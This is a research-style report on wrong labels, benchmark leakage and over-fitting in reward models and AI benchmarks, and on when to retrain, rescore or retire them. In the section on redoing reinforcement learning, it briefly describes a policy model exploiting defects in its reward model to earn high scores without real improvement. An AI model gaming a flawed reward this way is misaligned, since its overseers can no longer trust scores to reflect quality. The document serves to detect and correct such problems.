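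In the 2025 study, Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise in RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably come with better results on newer benchmarks. These retraining experiments all come from one company, and none isolates a single defect. They show that cleaning can raise benchmark scores considerably, but not that the cleaned labels are closer to what people want.

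### Skywork's reissue of its 2024 data

Soon after Skywork released its 80,000 pairs, Nathan Lambert, one of RewardBench's makers, found that many of the prompts also appeared in the benchmark. The overlap, which he describes in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, affected 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 items, mostly in mathematics and programming.

The overlap with the benchmark seems to have been accidental. Most of the overlapping prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset built by giving Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and letting it write the user's question. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the prompts and that the model then reproduced them. Leakage can therefore reach a preference dataset through the model that wrote its prompts.

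Skywork removed about 5,000 pairs, reissued the remaining 77,000 as version 0.2, and retrained both reward models. Their RewardBench scores rose slightly. Liu and colleagues later published the results of both versions on six other benchmarks, which give these averages:

| Reward model | RewardBench, before and after | Six other benchmarks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5 → 93.1 | 66.4 → 65.1 |
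| Gemma 2 27B | 93.8 → 94.3 | 66.6 → 67.4 |

Removing the overlap didn't lower the RewardBench scores, which suggests the overlap hadn't inflated them. One likely reason is that Lambert's search compared only the prompts, and a training pair with the same prompt but different responses doesn't reveal which response the benchmark counts as better. The effects on the other benchmarks went in opposite directions, and with one training run per version, chance could explain much of the change.

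The reissue still contained 445 prompts that matched the benchmark, but removing those too made almost no difference to the scores. Other developers had the same problem. Preference 700K, a widely used public collection, overlapped with 800 RewardBench items, more than Skywork's first version did.

The overlap made the RewardBench scores doubtful, but it was not a reason to think the reward models judged responses badly. In such a case, a developer can test the existing model on new items before paying for retraining. Skywork's retraining was still useful because it provided direct evidence that the overlap had not raised the scores.

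### A reward model that agrees with wrong keys

Land and Bikel's method flagged some preference items because strong models increasingly rejected their keys. Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B, a reward model near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, agreed with the flagged keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. That is suspicious in a model that otherwise performs so well, because a model that judged every response correctly would rarely agree with wrong keys.

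The other reward models mostly behaved like ordinary language models on these items, so the pattern isn't a general weakness of reward models. It also didn't appear on the multiple-choice mathematics and science questions.

Land and Bikel offer two explanations. One is accidental leakage. Skywork collected 40 million pairs from public datasets, and the benchmarks draw on many of the same sources, so those pairs could have included benchmark items or close copies. The other is over-optimisation, in which a developer fits a model too closely to particular benchmarks. Once a benchmark is public, it can influence what synthetic data people generate and which version of a model they release. A model could then learn a benchmark's recurring errors, such as ranking a short response above a complete one, without training on its items.

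Both explanations predict the same answers to these items, so analysing those answers can't decide between them. Searching the training data could, but Skywork hasn't released the data for this generation. A model might also share a benchmark's labelling habits for an unrelated reason, so Land and Bikel treat the 78% as a reason to investigate, not as proof of either explanation.

Liu and colleagues checked Skywork for overlap and removed every pair that shared 13 consecutive words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. They later searched for matches as short as five, this time including the responses, and used a language model to rule out common phrases. They report that none of the new matches was real leakage. These checks make verbatim copies less likely but don't rule out paraphrases.

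*Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Zhilin Wang, 2025) describes an indirect way to test for over-fitting without the training data. The 154 knowledge questions in JudgeBench tell the model to repeat its answer letter five times, for example "KKKKK". Wang removed this instruction and the repeated letters, a change that shouldn't affect which response is correct.

| Reward model | Original score | After the removal | Drop |
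|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama 8B, 40 million pairs | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2 Llama 8B, standard | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| 2024 Llama 8B, first version | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| 2024 Llama 8B, reissue | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The model trained on all 40 million pairs lost 21 questions and fell behind the standard version, which Skywork had trained on 26 million. The other 14 million pairs had failed the check, and Skywork had reversed their labels. Reversing failed labels had looked like a clear success in the smaller experiment, but here the benefit depended on an irrelevant detail of the test's wording. Wang's result gives reason to suspect that benchmark-fitting explains part of the earlier gains too, though 154 questions is a small sample.

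Wang's test doesn't show where the 78% came from either. The standard version's score, probably for the same version that Land and Bikel examined, dropped no more than the other models' scores. A drop of 13.6 points could come from leaked JudgeBench items or from training data written in the same format.

Leakage may also come from the base model. Skywork trained its Llama 8B and Qwen3 8B reward models on the same 26 million pairs, but the Llama model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks and the Qwen3 model 79.3. Llama may be a better starting point, or its earlier training data may have included some of the benchmark items. If it did, retraining the reward model from the same Llama model on cleaner pairs wouldn't remove that leakage.

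An auditor could narrow down the explanations by writing new prompts and building response pairs according to the rules that produced the wrong keys, such as pairing an over-shortened response with a complete one. If the reward model still preferred the wrong response, it would have learned the rule. If it preferred the wrong response only on the published items, leakage would be more likely.

The newer reward models may still be useful. On a set of preferences that Skywork had kept out of training, the standard Llama version agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. The set was Skywork's own, so a result from an outside tester would be more convincing.

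### Tests that cost less than retraining

A developer with suspicious labels can learn a good deal before retraining the full reward model.

The developer trains one small reward model on all the data and another without the flagged pairs, keeping everything else the same. To measure how much of any change comes from having less data, the developer trains a third model with an equal number of randomly chosen pairs removed. Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, because a difference of half a point may be noise.

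A small model is only a rough guide to a large one. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared Skywork reward models of different sizes in *One Bias After Another*, using questions that the models could judge correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the 0.6-billion-parameter model preferred it 43% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter model 24% of the time. A defect that matters in the small model may therefore matter less in the large one. A very small model may also fail to learn a subtle pattern that a larger one would.

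**The models need to be compared on newly labelled pairs**, because the old labels may be wrong and a public benchmark may have leaked into the training data. People need to label the new pairs without seeing either model's choice. They can skip pairs on which the models agree, since those don't affect which model is more accurate.

Suppose the two models disagree on 8% of new pairs, and people side with the cleaned model in 55% of those cases. The cleaned model is then 0.8 percentage points more accurate. Detecting this difference with random pairs would take about 4,800 human labels. If the developer first runs both models on those pairs, people need to label only the 384 or so on which the models disagree. The developer should also break down the results by type, because the difference can be small overall but large on, say, long responses.

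A more sensitive comparison uses the models' confidence as well as their choices. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, developed such a test to measure how typing errors and other disturbances affect a reward model, and a developer could adapt it to compare two models on the same pairs. For each pair, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that each model assigns to the response people preferred. The difference between the two probabilities is $\Delta M_i$, and the effect size is

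$$\hat e = \frac{\text{mean}(\Delta M_i)}{\text{standard deviation}(\Delta M_i)}$$

To check whether the effect could be due to chance, a program randomly reverses the signs of the differences thousands of times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the real one. The test can detect a change before any ranking reverses. But removing randomly flipped labels can make a model more confident without changing any of its choices, so higher confidence alone is a weak reason to retrain.

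The developer can compare the two reward models using best-of-N selection. A language model writes, for example, 16 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and each reward model selects the response it scores highest. If both select the same response for 950 prompts, the defect can affect at most 50 of the results, and people can compare those 50 pairs of responses. Two reward models trained on the same data with different seeds will also sometimes select different responses, so the developer should compare the number of differences with that baseline.

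Benchmark accuracy predicts fairly well how a reward model performs when selecting among responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses on seven tests and found a correlation of 0.87 between the results and the RewardBench 2 score. But because those models varied widely in quality, the correlation provides little evidence about two versions of one model that differ by a point. The developer should therefore run the selection test rather than infer its result from the score.

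Some biases have little effect on which answers a reward model chooses. Fein and colleagues reduced length bias in five reward models, then had the models choose among 64 answers to each mathematics problem. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the share of correct choices rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

They did this without retraining. They found the direction in the model's internal activity that separates long answers from short ones, and removed that component before the model calculated its reward. If $h$ is the internal activity and $p$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected activity is

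$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

Similar corrections reduced biases against expressions of uncertainty and towards answers in certain positions. With corrections for all three biases, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. A developer whose model learned one of these biases from bad labels might therefore avoid retraining.

The method is less promising for labels that annotators copied from a chatbot. Fein and colleagues found that every reward model they tested gave somewhat higher or lower rewards to text typical of particular language models, and they class this bias as too complex for a simple correction to remove. They suspect that the bias comes from the preference data but didn't test this by changing the labels. If copied labels have taught a reward model to favour a chatbot's style, and the cleaned small model chooses better responses, full retraining on new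 human labels is probably the only reliable fix.

### When to redo the model trained on the rewards

If a developer uses a reward model only to choose among finished responses, replacing it is enough, because the developer will use the new one for all future choices. If the old one filtered training data, the developer has to filter the data again and may have to repeat the training that used it. A model trained with reinforcement learning keeps the behavior it learned from the old rewards, even after the developer deletes the old reward model.

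Best-of-N selection can miss such habits because it covers only responses that the original model already produces, while reinforcement learning can lead the model to high-scoring responses that it would almost never have written before. The developer should therefore also test the trained model's own responses. People can compare them with responses from before reinforcement learning, and both reward models can score the two sets. If the trained model's responses score much higher on the old reward model, but the new reward model and the people rate them little or no better, the training probably exploited the defect, and the developer should redo it. If all three ratings improve by a similar amount, there is little reason to redo the training.

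A better benchmark score for the new reward model does not by itself justify the expense. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B, with reinforcement learning. The language model's average score on nine tests rose from 54.1 to about 60 with every reward model that suited the training setup, although those reward models' RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Results were much worse when a reward model came from a different base model or was trained on a different kind of prompt, even if its benchmark score was high.

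Liu and colleagues found that the choice of reward model mattered much more. They trained two language models with Skywork's 2024 and 2025 reward models and compared the averages on four chat tests:

| Language model | Before reinforcement learning | With the 2024 Llama 8B reward model | With the 2025 Llama 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.2 | 31.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.0 | 45.9 | 52.3 |

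The 2024 reward model scored 93.1 on RewardBench, yet training with it made Llama slightly worse. The results differ from Malik and colleagues' partly because the tests differ. Language models grade the chat tests, which reward style as well as substance, while the nine tests for Tulu include mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. The 2025 reward model had over 300 times as many training pairs as the 2024 model, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from better labels.

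The most direct evidence would come from two short training runs, one with the old reward model and one with the cleaned one. Both runs should start from the same language model, saved before reinforcement learning, and use the same prompts. To avoid the mismatch that Malik and colleagues observed, the cleaned reward model should also be trained from the same base model and on the same kind of prompts as the old one. If people can't tell the results apart, the developer can keep the existing language model and use the cleaned reward model for future training. If the cleaned reward model produces clearly better responses, the developer should repeat the full run from the saved language model. Continuing to train the existing language model with the new rewards would take less compute, but neither study tested whether that removes behaviors learned from the old rewards.

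## Which published results must be rescored or withdrawn

When a developer corrects a benchmark, the old scores stay in papers, on leaderboards and in the records of decisions that relied on them. Some scores take minutes to fix because the models' answers are still on file, but others can't be fixed because nobody kept the answers and the model is no longer available.

### Rescoring, rerunning and replacing

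FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes how Epoch repaired two of them in January 2026. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the answers it had stored and found that five models had solved it. The other had an error in its wording, which made the stored answers unusable, so Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10%, and two solved it. Epoch didn't retest weaker models, but one problem is worth only about two percentage points.

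The repair depends on what was wrong:

| Fault | Repair | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key or faulty grader | Rescore | The models' stored answers |
| Faulty tests for a coding task | Run the new tests on stored patches, or rerun the models if they could see the old tests | Stored patches or access to the models |
| Wrong or incomplete question | Correct it and rerun that item | Access to the models |
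| Leaked item | Replace it and run every model on the new one | A new item and access to the models |
| No single right answer | Accept every defensible answer and rescore, or drop the item | The stored answer or result for each item |

Rescoring can change results greatly. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules. On a set of tax questions in LegalBench, the scorer deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and marked it wrong, although the key was $259,487. It also rejected every correct answer of zero. After Xiao and Cai fixed both faults and rescored the same answers against the same keys, three models that had scored 8 or 9 out of 96 scored between 87 and 91.

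Xiao and Cai also tested the effect of errors in the questions themselves. OpenExempt, a benchmark on bankruptcy law, gives models some intermediate amounts as steps already solved, and some of these amounts are too low. Xiao and Cai adapted 69 of its cases and ran three models with both the original and revised amounts. Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 50 cases with the original amounts and 68 with the revised ones, while the other two models' scores hardly changed. Rescoring Haiku's original answers could not have recovered the 18 extra cases, because the faulty amounts had changed what it wrote.

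### Six corrected keys and two models

Suppose model A matches the answer key on 164 of 200 questions and model B on 161. An audit then corrects six answers in the key. Each model gains a mark wherever it gave the corrected answer and loses one wherever it gave the old one. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Model | Old score | Marks gained | Marks lost | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
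| Models swap places | A | 164 | 1 | 4 | 161 |
| Models swap places | B | 161 | 5 | 1 | 165 |
| Both rise, order holds | A | 164 | 5 | 1 | 168 |
| Both rise, order holds | B | 161 | 4 | 1 | 164 |

Both models were scored against the same wrong answer keys, so correcting the keys changes their order only if the errors favoured the leading model over the other by more than its lead.

Even if an old paper's authors didn't keep the models' answers, a quick check can show that a lead is safe. Correcting one key changes the gap between two models by at most two marks, when one model loses a mark and the other gains one. Correcting $k$ keys therefore can't overturn a lead of more than $2k$ marks. Here, a lead of 13 would be safe, but a lead of three is not.

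Xiao and Cai found that correcting a benchmark's answer keys can leave the ranking of models unchanged or alter it. In the tax part of the RuleArena benchmark, they corrected 27 of 300 answer keys, which had come from a program that skipped a required step. GPT-6 Luna's score rose from 241 to 261, Haiku's from 209 to 224 and Gemma 4 31B's from 195 to 220, so the ranking stayed the same. On the LegalBench questions, Luna had led by one mark but came last after the correction.

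Some changes in ranking don't matter, because small leads are often luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates how much chance affects 14 leaderboards. On 12 of them, several models share the leading tier, so a claim to first place was doubtful even before anyone corrected the answer key. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders could each plausibly rank anywhere from first to sixth. The top score also tends to be too high, since a model is more likely to come first if it was lucky. Adjusting for this lowered the top score by more than one percentage point on seven of the 14 leaderboards.

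### How much rankings change in practice

The strongest evidence that label errors can change leaderboard rankings comes from text-to-SQL benchmarks, which test whether an AI agent can turn a question into a query in SQL, a language for searching databases. The agent's query counts as correct if it returns the same result as a query written by a person. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of the examples in a widely used part of the BIRD benchmark. For example, one question is about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the person's query also counts kindergarten.

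The researchers drew 100 examples at random from BIRD's 1,534 development examples, corrected the 48 that had errors, and ran 16 agents on both versions. The agents' rankings on the two versions had a Spearman correlation of only 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to joint first. GSR fell from fourth to thirteenth although its score rose slightly, because other agents gained much more.

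The ranking on the 100 uncorrected examples had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set, so the small sample doesn't explain most of the change in order. The correlation of 0.32 is still imprecise because it comes from only 16 agents (p = 0.23, with a rough 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.7). The study shows that the order changed a good deal, but it doesn't show that the old leaderboard was worthless.

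Rescoring alone would have given a different ranking. Jin, Choi and colleagues had to reword 19 questions and correct the background notes for 17, so the agents had to answer again. When people corrected only the SQL keys, the ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking after full correction. Their corrected queries matched the questions as written, even when those questions were faulty or ambiguous.

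*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports much more stable rankings for image benchmarks that keep only pictures models fail to recognise. This filter also collects images with wrong labels, because a model that names the object correctly still counts as failing if the label is wrong. Using the new ImageNet labels from ReImageNet, Guo found that about 11% of all the images had a wrong label, compared with 61% of those that 66 classifiers all got wrong.

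ImageNet-Hard used a filter of this kind, and about half of its images come from ImageNet. Guo found that 32% of those have no correct label among the accepted answers, and scored 103 models on them again under two rules:

- **Lenient scoring** accepts every class that ReImageNet's annotators found in the image, and still accepts the original label. The best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%.
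- **Strict scoring** accepts only the classes that the annotators found, and leaves out images that contain none of ImageNet's classes. The same model rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, which may be no real change.

Lenient scoring can't lower a model's score, so the eight-point rise overstates the effect of the errors. Under strict scoring, the model gained marks on 26% of the images it had previously got wrong. It also lost marks on 13% of the images it had previously got right, because it had named something that wasn't in the picture.

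The rankings hardly changed. Guo measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order. Tau was 0.90 on a sample of 598 images from the whole benchmark, so about one pair in 20 swapped places. It was 0.93 under strict scoring of the ImageNet half, and no top-ten model moved by more than two places.

The 0.90 figure relies partly on two model judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Guo treated a label as wrong only if both marked it wrong. Among the ImageNet images in the sample, they caught just 40% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, they caught one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator found among 140 images, so the very small change in ImageNet-A scores after their corrections is not evidence that its labels are right. The strict result is more convincing because it uses human labels.

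The share of wrong keys is therefore a poor guide to how much a ranking will change. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, about the same share as Jin, Choi and colleagues corrected in their sample. Yet scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's summary of Epoch's posts, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Rankings probably change most when the models are close together and some of them tend to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the keys. Several BIRD keys, for example, wrongly counted duplicates. After the keys were corrected, CHESS gained marks because it had written correct queries for those examples, while an agent that had made the same mistake as the annotators lost some.

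### A published finding retested on corrected data

Research findings can also depend on faulty labels. Jin and Chen reported that language models reviewing computer programs rejected, on average, 41.9% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 60.7% when they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix.

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and checked the labels. The checking program had loaded the tests for one of the benchmarks, MBPP, but never ran them, so all 533 supposedly correct programs passed, as did 252 of the supposedly buggy ones. When Farrag ran the tests properly, 26 of the "correct" programs failed and no buggy program passed.

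| Models and labels | Rise in wrongly rejected programs |
|---|---|
| Original models, original labels | 18.8 points |
| Newer models, original labels | 5.4 points |
| Newer models, labels checked with the best available tests | 5.4 points |
| Newer models, labels checked again against the written requirements | 2.2 points |

Most of the drop came before Farrag changed any labels, so it must have other causes, such as the newer models or different settings. The labels did have an effect in the last check, which found defects in 79 programs that had passed the previous check and showed that many of the rejections counted as false were correct. Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected, so the final figure may be slightly too low.

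The finding still holds, since all six models wrongly rejected more programs when they had to explain and fix, but the effect on a programmer is much smaller than the original study suggested. The original paper therefore needs a corrected estimate rather than a retraction. If the answers from that paper's models still exist, rescoring them would show how much of the 18.8 points came from wrong labels.

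A result needs to be withdrawn if its main claim fails after rescoring, or if the known errors could overturn that claim and nobody can check it. Suppose a paper reports that one model beat another by three questions, and an audit later finds six wrong answers in the answer key. If the models' answers are lost and one of the models is no longer available, nobody can tell whether the claim still holds, so the result needs to be withdrawn. If the lead had been 30 questions, the result could stand, because six errors couldn't reverse a lead that large.

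### Correct, freeze or retire

Correcting and reissuing a benchmark makes the most sense when most of its items are sound and people still use it. FrontierMath took experts years of combined work, and discarding it over repairable faults would have been wasteful. In May 2026 Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it released a new version, described on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. The early warning let readers treat the old scores with caution before the new ones were ready.

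Reissued results rarely cover every old model, however. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, revised its set of tasks in January, partly because some had confusing descriptions or scoring errors. It uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. METR produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, which suggests that the old estimates for the other 19 models are still usable.

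Freezing a benchmark keeps old and new scores comparable. That matters most for long-term trends, because nobody can rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn. Researchers also need the old version to find out why a result changed. Farrag could separate the effect of the labels from that of the models only because the original programs and labels were still available. But a frozen benchmark continues to count some wrong answers as correct, so it is a poor basis for choosing between current models.

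Retiring a benchmark makes sense when correcting its answer key wouldn't make it informative again. In *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025), San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues list possible reasons for retirement, including leakage, a high error rate, outdated tasks, and scores so close to the maximum that they no longer separate models. They want retirement notices to work like retractions of scientific papers, with an explanation of how to interpret past results and a way to appeal. They also argue that AI companies have little incentive to retire benchmarks on which their models look good.

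Retiring a benchmark also has a drawback, since the replacement may be no better. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation after five months. Scale AI's repairs have since made Pro more accurate, but the best system now solves almost every task, so the benchmark is nearly useless for comparing the strongest models.

A developer can combine these policies by publishing a corrected version for new comparisons, keeping the old one online for research, and retiring both when they no longer distinguish between models. If other benchmarks have copied items from the original, their maintainers also need to know about the corrections, because Land and Bikel found that copied items keep their wrong labels.

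### What versions and stored answers make possible

Every published score should name the version of the benchmark it comes from. San Joaquin and colleagues want the version number to appear wherever the benchmark's name does. The number should change when the testing conditions change, as well as when the questions do. In November 2025, for example, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens for each FrontierMath problem, changed the version number, and retested some recent strong models. Without the new number, readers could have mistaken the effect of the larger token budget for progress in the models.

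Readers can see from a version number that two scores may not be comparable, but they can calculate the difference only from stored answers. For each item, a developer should keep the exact prompt, the model's full answer, the mark it received, and the versions of the model and grader. A record of right and wrong marks is enough to drop bad items but not to apply a new answer key, because it doesn't show which wrong answer the model gave. For an agent, the developer also needs a record of its actions. If publishing the answers would leak the questions, the developer can keep the answers private and do the rescoring itself.

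Stored answers can also help to test for leakage. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes how a benchmark on the meanings of words in context was corrected. On the 211 items whose labels changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 marks and lost five. A model that had memorised the old labels would have lost marks by repeating them, so the result is good evidence against memorisation on those items. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the benchmark, because a panel of models had helped to select the items that people reviewed. If the panel mostly flagged items on which models disagreed with the old label, it would have missed many wrong labels that models had memorised.

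### Which decisions to look at first

Wrong answer keys and overly strict tests make models look less capable than they are, but other errors inflate their scores. On ConditionalQA, a benchmark about policy documents, the official scorer skipped questions when the model gave no usable answer. When Xiao and Cai counted those as wrong, Gemma 4 31B fell from 58.0% to 47.2%, while Haiku, which had answered every question, stayed at 58.6%.

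Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found a larger error in his own use of τ-bench, which tests agents that serve simulated customers and update a database. To grade an agent, the benchmark resets the database and carries out the correct solution, but doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. Chen's software graded each session a second time after it had ended, when the database often contained the correct solution even if the agent had failed. Because Chen had recorded the agents' actions, he could replay them on a clean database. Success over 4,320 sessions fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first. The benchmark's own software grades before the reset, so this error doesn't affect the scores it produces.

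Results used in safety decisions should be rechecked before leaderboard results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) notes that many leading developers have committed to using measurements of specific abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 60 of 100 hacking tasks, and releases a model without them because it solved only 56. If an audit finds eight tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, the true result could be as high as 64, and the developer should rescore the model's attempts at once. Rescoring is less urgent for a model that solved 30, which would stay below the threshold even with all eight added.

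Whether a score that is too high or too low is more dangerous depends on what the test measures. In a test of hacking skill, an error that lowers the score can lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, while an error that raises it leads to unnecessary precautions. In a test of how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, the greater danger is a grader that is too lenient, because it raises the score. Safety benchmarks need particular attention because Wang, Bianchi and colleagues' audit reported major problems in them more often than in any other field.

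Errors in the analysis matter as much as errors in the test items. In March 2026 METR described a mistake in its statistical model. Correcting it reduced the estimated time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. A 20% cut would lower a reported time horizon of ten hours to eight, enough to reverse a decision that depended on a nine-hour threshold.

No published case appears to show a developer reversing a safety decision because a benchmark was corrected. This is weak evidence that the decisions were sound, since developers often base them on private tests that outsiders can't audit. San Joaquin and colleagues propose that the European Union's AI Office keep a list of retired benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and that companies selling models in the EU update their documentation when a benchmark they used is added to the list.

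A developer with limited time should start with models that are still in use and scored close to a safety threshold. It should then check other decisions that are still in force, such as a hospital's choice of a model, and research findings that other work builds on. Old leaderboard positions can wait. If the developer has lost the model's answers from a test that informed a safety decision, it should rerun the test on that model while it still can.
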